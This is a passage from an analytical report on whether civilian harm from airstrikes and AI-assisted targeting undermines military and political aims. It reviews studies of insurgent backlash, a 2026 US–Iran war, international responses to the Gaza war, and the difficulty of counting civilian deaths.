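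Civilian deaths probably do not explain why attacks increase after a leader is killed, because a missile that misses him may kill just as many bystanders. Rigterink's results fit a loss of control better, since experienced leaders often restrain their men and a successor may be unable to. Political Science Now reports that the attacks that followed were often against civilian and private targets, which researchers do not think leaders usually choose. The main objection is that hits may not be entirely a matter of luck. A leader whose group is already losing discipline may be easier to betray and kill, and the group's attacks might have increased anyway.

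If Rigterink is right, a strike that kills the correct man and harms no one else can still lead to more violence, so even a perfectly accurate targeting system would not prevent it.

Drones may also change where militants operate. Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, accept evidence that drones kill fewer civilians than other kinds of force. But they argue that strikes push militants from the countryside into cities, where the militants turn to attacking civilians. Johnston and Sarbahi's check on neighbouring areas would miss this if the militants had gone to a distant city such as Karachi.

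The evidence that drone strikes increase recruitment is weaker than the public debate suggests. *Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing*, a review of research on American strikes, concludes that drones generally cause resentment of the United States where they are used, but that the evidence does not support claims that this resentment increases recruitment or sympathy for terrorism. It also reports estimates that civilians may have made up more than 20 per cent of those killed between 2002 and 2012, but only 3.5 to 4.4 per cent between 2013 and 2021, so findings from the early years may not apply to the later ones. Militant groups don't publish membership figures, so the lack of evidence that recruitment rose is only weak evidence that it didn't.

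Comparisons across countries over longer periods are more favourable to drones. Researchers writing for the MIT Center for International Studies examined all 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2001 and 2019, and looked at yearly effects because some critics expect the backlash to take time. They found less terrorism in countries with drone programmes. But a government that buys armed drones usually also spends more on intelligence, police and special forces, so it is hard to know how much of the decline the drones caused.

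### Wars that governments won by force

Jacqueline Hazelton's book *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) challenges the backlash theory with cases from a much longer period. Hazelton uses detailed histories of campaigns in Malaya, Greece, the Philippines, Oman, El Salvador and Turkey to examine why Western-backed governments have defeated insurgencies. She argues that these governments carried out few of the reforms they promised, or waited until they had largely won, although Western officers often cite such victories as proof that good government and restraint win over the population.

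In Hazelton's account, governments won these wars by doing three things. They made deals with rival elites, such as local strongmen, who could bring them fighters and information. They used force to control civilians and cut the insurgents off from food, money and recruits. They also attacked the insurgents directly until the group could no longer fight effectively. In Malaya, for example, the British moved about half a million rural people into guarded settlements. Many resented the move, but the settlers could no longer easily feed the guerrillas.

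This argument can hold even if civilians neither like nor forgive the government, because angry people may still be unable to help the insurgents. Civilian harm could therefore cause the resentment that surveys find without changing who wins the war.

The main objection is that Hazelton studied successes. If brutal governments won six wars and lost twenty others, a study of only the six would make brutality look effective. The Soviet Union used enormous force in Afghanistan and still withdrew. Comparing events within each campaign lets a historian check whether reforms came before or after the insurgents weakened, but it cannot show how often the same methods fail, or whether these governments would have won sooner with less harm to civilians.

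Hazelton's cases also give little support to the idea that airstrikes alone can win a war. The governments in those cases had troops and local allies who could hold villages, guard roads and control food. A military that mainly bombs from a distance causes some of the same resentment without gaining that control. Deals with local elites also matter, and an airstrike that kills a potential ally's relatives could wreck such a deal.

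### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. The table sets them beside the main evidence for backlash from earlier wars.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condra and Shapiro, Iraq | More and fewer civilian deaths | Insurgent attacks | Weeks | More attacks after deaths |
| Condra and colleagues, Afghanistan | More and fewer civilian casualties, mostly from ground forces | Insurgent attacks | Months | More attacks after casualties |
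| Dell and Querubin, Vietnam | More and less bombing | Insurgent presence and local government | Until US withdrawal | Stronger insurgents |
| Mukaigawara and colleagues, Iraq | More and fewer airstrikes, then more and less civilian harm | Insurgent attacks | Two weeks | More attacks after strikes, no clear effect of harm |
| Lyall, Afghanistan | Places with and without strikes or mock runs | Insurgent attacks | 90 days | More attacks after both |
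| Lyall, Chechnya | Shelled and unshelled villages | Insurgent attacks | 90 days | Fewer attacks |
| Johnston and Sarbahi, Pakistan | Weeks with more and fewer drone strikes | Terrorist attacks | A few weeks | Fewer attacks in the week of a strike |
| Rigterink, Pakistan | Strikes that hit or missed leaders | Terrorist attacks | Six months | More attacks after hits |
| Hazelton, six countries | Events within successful campaigns | Defeat of the insurgency | Years | Force and elite deals succeeded |

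The clearest difference is between studies of civilian deaths and studies of strikes. Condra and Shapiro compared weeks with more and fewer deaths, but they did not hold the number of military operations constant. Weeks with more patrols and airstrikes also have more accidental deaths on average. If operations themselves provoke attacks, they may explain some of the effect that Condra and Shapiro attribute to the deaths. Chance played a large part in those deaths, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

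The Iraqi results may conflict less than they seem to. An average airstrike could provoke about five attacks because insurgents want to look strong, while a typical incident that kills civilians could add at most one more. Civilian harm would then have a real effect, but a small one compared with that of bombing. This reading fits both studies' estimates, although neither estimate is reliable enough to prove it.

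If strikes provoke retaliation however carefully crews avoid civilians, the advice to a commander would also change. Suppose targeting software raises strikes from 100 to 300 a month and halves civilian deaths per strike. At five retaliatory attacks per strike, the 200 additional strikes would lead to 1,000 additional attacks. Limiting the number of strikes would reduce retaliation more than improving accuracy would, which matters when deciding what a targeting system should optimise. The figure of five comes from a period when insurgents could easily reach American troops across Iraq, so it may be far too high for a campaign with few soldiers on the ground.

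The presence of American troops may also help explain why some results from Pakistan differ. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan could answer an airstrike by shooting at the next patrol. Militants in Pakistan's tribal areas had no American patrols nearby, so to show resolve they had to attack Pakistani forces or civilians, or plan a more difficult attack abroad. Johnston and Sarbahi studied terrorist attacks inside Pakistan, and a drop in attacks on tribal elders does not show whether the same groups were preparing to hit Americans elsewhere.

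How insurgents organise themselves could matter as much as civilian harm. Kocher and colleagues used it to explain the contrast between Chechnya and Vietnam. But it would not explain why the same Pakistani groups became less violent in one analysis and more violent in another.

The easiest difference to check is how long after a strike each study measured its effects. Disruption takes effect at once, because men who are dead or hiding can't attack. Retaliation to show resolve should follow within days or weeks, and recruitment within months. A single strike could therefore reduce attacks in the first week, increase them in the second and bring in new fighters months later. Johnston and Sarbahi looked at only a few weeks and could establish an effect only for the week of the strike. Mukaigawara and colleagues looked at two weeks, and they acknowledge that grievances may still contribute to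 violence in the long term. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by following the same strikes for a year, using the same measure of civilian harm throughout.

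## Political costs with allies, publics and enemy states

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from wars against insurgents. But the largest air campaign yet fought with AI targeting was in the 2026 US and Israeli war with Iran, a war between states, where strikes can backfire in different ways.

### When the enemy is a state

In Berman and colleagues' model, a government that gets no tips from civilians has no chance of controlling an area. But the United States was not trying to control Iranian districts, and it could look for radar stations and missile depots with satellites, drones and intercepted signals, so civilians who hated the bombing usually had no tips to withhold. Recruitment matters less too, because a state can conscript soldiers, and Iran's retaliation depended more on missiles and drones than on volunteers.

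The theory that armed groups strike back to show resolve carries over better to states. A government also has a reputation to protect, and it can choose when and where to retaliate. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) describes Iran's response to US strikes in June 2025 as apparently designed to show resolve without starting a regional war.

The most important question in such a war is whether the enemy government gives in. Suppose that giving in would mean losing something worth *V*, that holding out would bring further damage equal to *c*, and that *q* is the chance that the attacker gives up first. Holding out is worthwhile if *q* × *V* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*V*. If *V* is 10 and *c* is 3, the government needs more than a 30 per cent chance of outlasting the attacker. More strikes might double *c* and raise that threshold to 60 per cent, so a government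 that put its chances at 40 per cent would give in. But if the same strikes raised fuel prices and turned the attacker's voters and allies against the war, its chances might rise to 70 per cent, and it would hold out.

Things other than civilian deaths could also raise *q*. If leaders expect to lose power or their lives by giving in, *V* may be so large that no realistic number of strikes would change their minds.

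### Four war aims and 13,000 targets

The White House's *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) quotes the four aims that the press secretary listed on 4 March, five days into the war. They were to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and the industry that produces them, annihilate its navy, stop its allied armed groups from destabilising the region, and guarantee that it never obtained a nuclear weapon. President Trump also encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government, and on 6 March he demanded unconditional surrender.

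US forces bombed more targets in the first 100 hours of the strikes than the coalition against Islamic State had in over six months, according to Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026). DefenseScoop reported in *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) that they had hit more than 5,500 targets by 11 March, which is about 460 a day. Trump reportedly said that day that there was "practically nothing left to target", but US forces hit about 7,500 more targets over the next 26 days. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all the strikes.

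The table compares the aims with the results, based mainly on Geo News' *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026), a Reuters assessment from June, and Price's *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (2026), from late August.

| Aim | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the missiles and their industry | After a month, US sources put a third of the arsenal as destroyed and another third as probably damaged, destroyed or buried | Iran was still firing missiles and drones at countries that host US bases in July |
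| Annihilate the navy | US forces destroyed 161 ships | Small boats, mines and drones kept the Strait of Hormuz largely closed |
| Stop the allied armed groups | Iran could no longer reliably send them advanced weapons, according to a US admiral | Iran would not end its support, and Hezbollah refused to disarm |
| Guarantee no nuclear weapon | Little | US intelligence still estimated in May that Iran could build a weapon in under a year |
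| Change the regime (not on the official list) | The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei | Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded him, and the government kept control |

The campaign achieved most on the first two aims, which largely involve destroying things, a task targeting software helps with. The nuclear aim depended on about 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, which officials believe lies buried under sites bombed in 2025. Experts told Price that seizing it without Iran's permission would require a large force of ground troops.

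Even for missiles, destroying most of them did not remove the threat. If the chance of a tanker being hit on one passage through the strait fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, an owner with a ship and cargo worth $200 million would still face an expected loss of $2 million per trip, and many owners would stay away. Before the war, the strait was open to everyone and about a fifth of the world's oil passed through it. By August, reopening it had become one of Washington's main goals.

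A ceasefire in April and a preliminary agreement in June did not settle the war. *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (Holland and Alashray, 2026) reported that Trump declared the ceasefire over in July. US forces bombed Iran again that month. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described a shift from sustained military pressure to economic pressure by late August.

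In November Iran again refused to send its uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). Three days later Trump posted that the United States didn't need a deal, according to the same outlet's *Trump Appears to Dismiss Talks Between JD Vance and Top Iran Officials* (2026). On 18 November, Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) described talks as frozen and a US naval blockade as still in place.

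### Was civilian harm the reason?

Fast targeting clearly did not achieve most of the political aims, but this does not show that civilian deaths, or even the speed of targeting, caused the failure.

Iran's demands are the best evidence against blaming civilian harm for its refusal to make concessions. Chatham House found that Iran's red lines in July, including enriching uranium on its own soil, were much the same as before the war. Iran had already refused these concessions, so it did not need the deaths at the Minab school as a reason to keep refusing. The deaths might have stopped it from softening later, but nobody can isolate that effect, because US missiles hit the school on the same day that strikes killed the supreme leader.

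Other explanations are at least as good. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) judged that the military objectives were probably always unrealistic, given the forces and strategies used. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Months Into the Iran War* (2026) says that Trump backed away from threats of heavier attacks because the United States lacked enough interceptors to protect its allies and bases. Economic pressure also had limits, because China buys more than 80 per cent of Iran's oil exports and could retaliate against the United States.

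Backlash might explain the failure to bring down the regime better than it explains the war's other results. Chatham House argues that foreign attack lets authoritarian governments present themselves as defenders of the nation, and that opposition movements hesitate to mobilise under bombardment. A foreign attack could have these effects even if every bomb hit a military target. Similarly, Lyall found that insurgent attacks in Afghanistan rose after airstrikes and that civilian casualties explained little of the increase. Fear is another possible explanation for the regime's survival, since the security forces had brutally suppressed nationwide protests only weeks before the war.

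Accurate targeting may also have made a settlement harder to reach, apart from any civilian harm, by killing so many of Iran's leaders. In April Trump said that Iran was having a "hard time" working out who was in charge, according to a caption in *Most Americans say there was not sufficient reason to start war* (Guskin, 2026). The claim may not be true, since Trump had an obvious motive for portraying the enemy as in disarray.

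There is also no slower campaign to compare with this one. Striking 50 targets a day instead of 340 would not have recovered the buried uranium, and might have given Iran more time to fire its missiles. The war strongly suggests that a very high strike rate is not enough for strategic success, but it provides little evidence that a lower rate would have worked better.

### Allies in the Gulf

Allies can put pressure on a country in ways that a bombed population cannot, because they provide it with bases, airspace and diplomatic support. Summers warns that even a lawful strike can split a coalition, and US partners in the Gulf did become less sure of the United States. On 7 August Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Pakistan and Turkey, while the United Arab Emirates chose closer ties with Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations sees both moves as hedges against declining American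 influence.

These governments had good reasons to hedge that were unrelated to Iranian civilians. Iran had fired on several countries that host US forces, and the closure of the strait threatened the region's trade. Trump also threatened to bomb Oman, an American partner that was negotiating with Iran over the strait. The Saudi agreement is hard to interpret because its signatories have not published the text. Pakistan and Turkey also did not send forces when Yemen's Houthis fired on Saudi Arabia two days later.

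### American opinion before and after Minab

Americans were sceptical of the war before it began. In YouGov's *Few Americans support USA military action against Iran* (2026), a poll taken a week before the first strikes, 49 per cent opposed attacking Iran and 27 per cent supported it. In the first week of the war, 56 per cent opposed military action and 44 per cent supported it, according to PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds*.

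There is no clear sign that Minab turned Americans against the war that week, although many people may not yet have known who had hit the school. Opposition was 49 per cent in the poll before the war and 56 per cent in the one after it began, but about a quarter of people in the first poll took neither side, and nobody did in the second. Among those who took a side, opposition was 64 per cent before and 56 per cent after. Neither comparison is reliable, because the polls also worded the question differently. PBS News reports that support in its own series had stayed fairly steady since January.

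Disapproval of Trump's handling of Iran rose later, from 54 per cent in early March to 60 per cent in late April, but by then Americans had other reasons to be unhappy. In YouGov's *Nearly all Americans say conflict with Iran is raising gas prices* (2026), 69 per cent said in March that the war was raising gas prices a lot. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* notes that 13 US service members had died. In a June CBS News/YouGov poll, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Almost 8 in 10 Americans say US should end Iran conflict now*, 78 per cent wanted the United States to end the war "now".

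None of these questions was about civilian deaths. A pollster could have measured the effect of Minab by reminding a random half of respondents about the school before asking whether they supported the war. Without such a test, fuel prices are a better-supported explanation for the later discontent than the school.

Iran called the Minab strike a war crime, and the United States replied that it never intentionally targets civilians, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Senators demand Pentagon release Iran school strike investigation findings*. ARY News' *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded* (2026) reported that Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week in July to disclose its findings. The report was still unpublished three months later. Moffett explains that the UN mission based its finding that the strike was probably a war crime on the failure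 to do everything feasible to verify the target.

According to Hudson, the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and strike recommendations. Hudson wants Congress to go further and require a temporary suspension of such software after grave civilian harm. Minab made these proposals more urgent, but the committee may have had other reasons for acting.

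### Courts and arms suppliers after Gaza

The war in Gaza produced more formal penalties. Israel depends on foreign suppliers for aircraft, parts and ammunition, so governments and courts abroad had some power over its campaign.

| Date | Decision | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2024 | The International Court of Justice ordered Israel to prevent acts of genocide and allow in aid, but did not order a ceasefire | Risk to Palestinians' rights under the Genocide Convention |
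| 12 February 2024 | A Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel | Clear risk of serious violations of the laws of war |
| 2 September 2024 | The UK suspended about 30 of 350 arms export licences | Access for aid and the treatment of detainees |
| 21 November 2024 | The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister | Starvation as a method of war, among other alleged crimes |
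| 8 August 2025 | Germany stopped approving exports of arms that Israel could use in Gaza | Israel's plan to take Gaza City |
| 21 September 2025 | The UK, Canada and Australia recognised a Palestinian state | Keeping a two-state settlement possible |

Gallup found that American approval of Israel's military action in Gaza also fell, from 50 per cent in November 2023 to 32 per cent in July 2025.

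These are real strategic setbacks, and suffering in Gaza was central to most of them. But they are only partly a reaction to airstrikes, and none of the decisions rested on the use of AI. The Dutch ruling is the most relevant to the claim about targeting, because it concerned aircraft that were bombing Gaza. The British government said it could not reach a firm conclusion about how Israel was conducting the fighting, and based its decision on aid and detainees instead. A targeting system that halved deaths per strike would not have changed either of those grounds.

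### Whether people judge machines more harshly

AI might still add to the political cost if people blame a government more for a death that a machine helped cause. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested related attitudes in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), a survey experiment with American respondents about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Support for these weapons depended significantly on whether people believed they made more or fewer errors than human-operated ones. Concern about who would be responsible for a mistake had no significant effect.

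If that result applies to targeting software, a government could limit the political damage by showing that its system makes fewer mistakes than people do. An error like the one at Minab would be especially damaging because it would undermine that argument. But the experiment measured support for a type of weapon, not blame after a particular strike, and people may feel differently about software that only recommends targets. A closer test would describe the same strike and deaths to all participants and vary only whether an analyst or a program had proposed the target.

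Governments have also concentrated on full autonomy. Moffett reports that in September 2026 more than 70 states supported moving forward with negotiations on a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons. Such a treaty might not cover a system like Maven, which leaves final approval to a person.

### The case for paying the cost

Some governments and analysts accept this political damage for the sake of security. CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?* notes that Iran no longer has viable air defences, so Israel can bomb it again even after a ceasefire. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* considers final victory unattainable, but argues that the United States and its allies should consolidate their gains and keep Iran weaker than it was in 2023. The campaign achieved a good deal if the aim was to weaken Iran for some years, but by November it had done very little to change what Iran's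 government would accept. The Stimson Center concludes that the war was not worth it for the United States.

Political damage can also fade. Germany lifted its restrictions on 24 November 2025, after a ceasefire in Gaza and less than four months after imposing them. A government that expects its suppliers to return that quickly may reasonably decide to wait. Other damage lasts longer. An arrest warrant has no expiry date, and American approval of Israel's campaign fell over twenty months.

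Speed can also protect people. US commanders said that by 10 March Iran's drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and its missile attacks by 90 per cent since the start of the war. Some of that decline may be due to Iran saving its weapons for a longer fight, which is how Chatham House describes its strategy. But if destroying launchers quickly stopped even part of the early barrage from continuing, it probably saved lives in Israel and the Gulf, and any count of total harm should take those lives into account.

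The strongest humanitarian argument for speed is that a short war kills fewer people than a long one. That argument would have applied to Iran only if the fast campaign had ended the war. Trump predicted four to five weeks of fighting, but US forces were bombing Iran again in July. The war had also spread to Lebanon, where Hezbollah entered the fighting on 2 March. By mid-June, Israel's airstrikes and ground invasion there had killed nearly 3,700 people.

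## Why civilian harm and its effects are hard to measure

Most research on backlash relies on counts of dead civilians, and those counts contain large errors. A death enters a military's official count only if someone notices it, classifies the victim as a civilian, traces the strike to the right force and persuades that force to accept the report. Mistakes at these steps usually make the count too low, but some make it too high.

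### One death in Jamaame

On 15 November 2025, US forces carried out airstrikes on Jamaame, a town in southern Somalia. The Guardian (2026) reconstructed the attack from witness accounts, video and X-rays, and found that at least 12 civilians died, eight of them children. Farhiyo Hassan Nuur, 26, and her ten-month-old daughter died in the ruins of their house while her husband was out borrowing a motorcycle to take them to safety.

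American investigators rely heavily on overhead video, which would probably not show a body under rubble. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, examined more than 1,300 US assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The footage often lasted only seconds or minutes, while rescuers often held back for fear of a second strike. In one case from June 2016, the military concluded that a strike on a motorcycle had injured two civilians. Reporting on the ground found five dead and four injured, most of them in places the camera could not see.

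Early death tolls can also be too high, as Iranian state media's toll for the Minab school apparently was. A researcher may count one death twice if two reports spell the victim's name differently.

Somebody must then decide whether the dead person was a civilian. This is easier for a mother at home with a baby than for a man of the same age in territory that al-Shabaab controls. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* excludes from its count people who lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. After a US strike at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, Central Command counted 16 fighters and four civilians. It did not class another 60 of the dead as civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. Depending on who those 60 people were, civilians made up between 5 and 80 per cent of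 the dead.

How a government classifies the people it kills can also remove a whole campaign from the civilian count. US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific have killed more than 200 people since September 2025, according to NDTV. The administration calls those killed "narco-terrorists", and the official civilian total for 2025 includes none of them, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Civilian deaths can also be overcounted, because a fighter's family may call him a civilian to avoid trouble or get compensation, and insurgents gain from inflating the toll.

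Attribution is easier than usual in Jamaame, because US Africa Command announced the next day that it had carried out airstrikes in the area. Somali ground troops also took part, though, and may have caused some of the damage. Witnesses told The Guardian that the deaths came from missiles, not mortars.

In Iraq and Syria, the military often could not find records of its own strikes. Of the rejected claims of civilian harm that Hathaway and Khan studied, officers dismissed more than half because they found no record of a strike in the area. But journalists repeatedly found errors in those records. For one strike near Raqqa, the military gave Airwars coordinates more than 100 kilometres from the target. One assessing officer wrote that the strike log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes".

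Attribution errors can blame one side for deaths the other caused, which matters a great deal in studies of which side faces a backlash for killing civilians. In Condra and Shapiro's Iraqi data, 397 incidents involved both Coalition forces and insurgents. When *Online Supporting Evidence for “Who Takes the Blame”* excludes these incidents, the estimated effect of Coalition killings on later attacks rises by about 40 per cent, while the effect of insurgent killings falls by nearly half and is no longer statistically significant.

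Finally, a death enters the official count only if the military accepts the report of it. By June 2026 the military had not admitted any civilian deaths in Jamaame, and it refused to give The Guardian its assessment. The Pentagon's test is whether it is "more likely than not" that civilian casualties occurred. Suppose investigators have ten reports of one death each, and each has a 40 per cent chance of being true. About four people have probably died, but the official count is zero. If each report had a 60 per cent chance of being true, the count would be ten, although probably only about six people had died. The rule therefore undercounts deaths where evidence is thin, as it often is when nobody visits the site. In the records from Iraq and Syria, officials visited the site in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only one more.

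The official count can be far too low even if no single step fails badly. If 60 per cent of deaths are noticed, and investigators correctly classify 80 per cent of those, correctly attribute 80 per cent of the correctly classified deaths and accept 70 per cent of the correctly attributed ones, about 27 of every 100 deaths reach the official record.

### Official and independent counts

Airwars (2022) compared the number of civilian deaths that the United States had conceded with the lowest estimates from local reports. The US had conceded over a third of the minimum estimate for the battle of Mosul, but only 3 per cent for the battle of Deir Ezzor, in eastern Syria, where it admitted fewer than 30 deaths against a minimum of 695. For the whole war against Islamic State, the US had conceded about 1,400 deaths, while Airwars' minimum estimate for the coalition was 8,192.

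Nobody knows the true number of deaths, so these percentages are not shares of it. Airwars' minimum could be too high if local sources counted fighters as civilians, or too low if whole families died and nobody reported it. Access may explain part of the difference between the battles, since reporters could later walk through Mosul and question survivors. How deaths are grouped by place probably matters too, because Airwars' figures for Deir Ezzor include Baghuz.

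The difference in undercounting between the two battles is a bigger problem for research on backlash than the undercounting itself. If the military acknowledged one death in three everywhere, researchers could still compare places. But if 300 civilians died in each of two cities, and the military acknowledged 100 deaths in one and nine in the other, the second city would look eleven times safer. If people in both cities reacted equally strongly, a researcher using official figures would find the same backlash after nine acknowledged deaths as after 100, and might conclude that civilian deaths hardly matter.

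Official records can also mislead about why civilians die. The military had mistaken civilians for fighters in only 4 per cent of the cases it accepted, against 17 per cent at the sites that New York Times reporters visited. The military acknowledged dead or injured children in 27 per cent of accepted cases, against 62 per cent at the visited sites. The reporters did not choose sites at random, so their percentages may not apply to the whole war. Even so, a developer who trusted the official records might put too little effort into preventing mistaken identity.

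In Yemen the gap is narrower. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a September report that counted 208 people killed and 341 wounded by US strikes during Trump's second term. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed and 243 wounded in 2025. All 153 died in three strikes, and Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026, so the gap may shrink. For a strike at Saada, the official report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses the two numbers. The total of 153 deaths is correct only if 68 civilians were killed at Saada.

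### Fewer people to do the counting

In mid-2021 Africa Command omitted the number of militants it had killed from several announcements about Somalia. Responsible Statecraft's *Is the US military backtracking on airstrikes transparency?* (2021) warned that publishing only civilian deaths makes it harder to check whom the military classes as a civilian. The command later resumed publishing militant death counts, but in May 2025 it "temporarily" stopped releasing any casualty figures from Somalia. The Guardian reported that it was still withholding them a year later. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded 123 US airstrikes in Somalia in 2025, more than six times as many as in 2024.

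The Pentagon still reports some cases. Its annual report mentions three open cases from Africa but does not identify the strikes. Human Rights Watch's *US military claims legal compliance amid unlawful killings* (2026) places the three cases in Somalia.

Most of the Pentagon staff who worked on civilian harm have gone. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to prevent, investigate and respond to such harm. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the programme shrank from just under 200 people to around two dozen. Central Command's team went from 16 people to one, after the command told Hegseth that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, found that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection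 Center of Excellence, which trains staff and studies past incidents, went from 40 people to nine.

The loss of a database may matter as much as the loss of staff. The military had planned to start using a common system for recording civilian harm in October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department may no longer be able to comply with the civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires. Hegseth had not formally announced a decision on the programme by April 2026, but its steering committee had stopped meeting and several commands had stopped work. Slow hiring and weak oversight had delayed the plan even before the cuts.

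In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed rebuilding its civilian protection programme with 70 full-time staff. Officials were still considering a partial restoration at the end of August, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). In September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian protection group it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, 2026).

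These changes make official figures harder to compare from year to year. Singh and Ali (2026) report that the Pentagon's count rose from two civilian deaths in 2024 to 153 in 2025. More thorough counting probably doesn't explain the rise, because the programme was losing staff. But a fall in a later year could mean either that strikes had become safer or that fewer people were looking for civilian deaths.

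### What each kind of record misses

Researchers usually have to combine sources that someone built for another purpose.

| Source | What it captures best | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Military event records, such as SIGACTs | The time, place and type of attacks on troops | Violence where no troops were present, and raids that drew no return fire |
| Media-based counts, such as Iraq Body Count and ACLED | Deaths that journalists, hospitals or morgues report | Remote places, later deaths from injuries, and some exact dates |
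| Investigations by reporters or groups such as Airwars | Who died, how, and often who was responsible | Incidents that nobody reported or that investigators could not reach |
| Satellite images | Damage in places that reporters cannot enter | Who was there, as in the Iraqi study that counted damaged homes as civilian harm |
| Surveys | Losses and opinions that appear in no other record | Households in which everyone died or fled, and answers that people are afraid to give |

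The Iraqi SIGACT records that researchers use leave out operations that Coalition forces started and in which nobody fired back. The records are therefore most complete where insurgents are strong enough to shoot back. These gaps make it harder to settle whether strikes or civilian deaths provoke insurgents. If soldiers raid ten houses in a month, kill two unarmed men in one of them and meet no resistance, the records will include none of the raids, though a newspaper may report the deaths. When insurgents later bomb a patrol, a researcher will see two deaths followed by a bombing, although the other nine raids may have done as much to provoke it.

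The recorded dates of deaths can also be wrong. When Condra and Shapiro knew of killings only through morgue reports, they assigned them to the first day of a month. Their study compares one week with the next, and such a death could appear weeks from its real date. They checked that this did not change their main results.

A dataset may show zero deaths because nobody died or because nobody could report a death. Qadirli (2026), in *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns*, looked at ACLED's figures for Israel's 12-day campaign against Iran in June 2025. ACLED estimated that strikes on two days in Tehran's District 5 exposed about 752,000 people to harm, but it recorded no deaths. In District 1, two strikes exposed about 456,000 people and killed around 62 and 80. Exposure counts people living nearby, so the District 5 strikes may have killed nobody. But limited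 access and fragmented reporting also made deaths hard to confirm, and after a short campaign ends, people can still die from their injuries or because hospitals were damaged.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the number of unrecorded deaths by comparing two lists. If one list has 60 names, another has 50 and 30 names appear on both, the second list includes half of the people on the first. If it also includes half of everyone who died, the total is about 100. This method works only if the lists are independent. Most of the US assessments that Hathaway and Khan examined began with a report from Airwars, so a death that Airwars missed would probably be missing from the military's records too. The two lists would therefore overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimated total would be too low.

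### Signs of success that conflict

Strategic success can't be counted directly, so researchers infer it from indicators such as attacks, tips from civilians, public opinion and control of territory. The same change in an indicator can reflect either success or failure.

| What analysts observe | If the government is winning | If insurgents have taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer attacks on troops | Insurgents have lost fighters | Troops no longer go there |
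| Fewer tips | There is little left to report | People are afraid to call |
| More praise for whoever holds the area | People like how they live | People are afraid to complain |
| Officials travel to the area | They live and work there | They visit by day and leave before dark |

These signs can also conflict with tactical results. US airstrikes in Somalia reached a record in 2025, yet The Guardian reported in June 2026 that al-Shabaab's threat had grown and that its forces had come within 20 miles of the capital. The number of strikes and the location of al-Shabaab's forces are not enough to determine whether the strikes did little good or the United States struck more because al-Shabaab was advancing.

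The choice of time window can change the result even when researchers agree on what to measure. Condra and Shapiro found more attacks in the week after the Coalition killed civilians. *Online Supporting Evidence for “Who Takes the Blame”* repeats the test using average attacks over four weeks. The estimated rise per death falls from 0.0027 attacks per 100,000 people to 0.0009 and is no longer statistically significant. In Shia districts, the estimate is significantly negative. The two national estimates may still be consistent, because a rise of 0.0027 that lasted one week would average about 0.0007 over four, but a researcher with only monthly data would have reported no backlash.

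A longer window can catch slow effects like the one in Afghanistan, but other battles, elections and offensives add noise to the comparison. Researchers who try several windows are also more likely to find an effect that does not exist. With five independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one such false result is about 23 per cent. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the window before they see the results.

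### What software would learn from these records

A drone crew can often see within minutes whether a missile hit a truck, and staff log the result. Evidence of civilian harm may take years to emerge. In 2025, after outside organisations sent it information, U.S. Africa Command reopened the case of an April 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, and accepted that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child it had already acknowledged. The 38-day campaign against Iran ended long before the Pentagon had finished investigating the school that U.S. forces hit on the first day. A model that engineers updated during that campaign could have learned from thousands of damage reports, but from few or no completed investigations of civilian harm.

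Crews record video to assess battle damage, and Hathaway and Khan found that nobody was routinely assigned to look for harmed civilians unless someone reported harm. The assessment forms also had no boxes for causes, such as an outdated map or a mistaken identity, so the forms would be hard to turn into training data.

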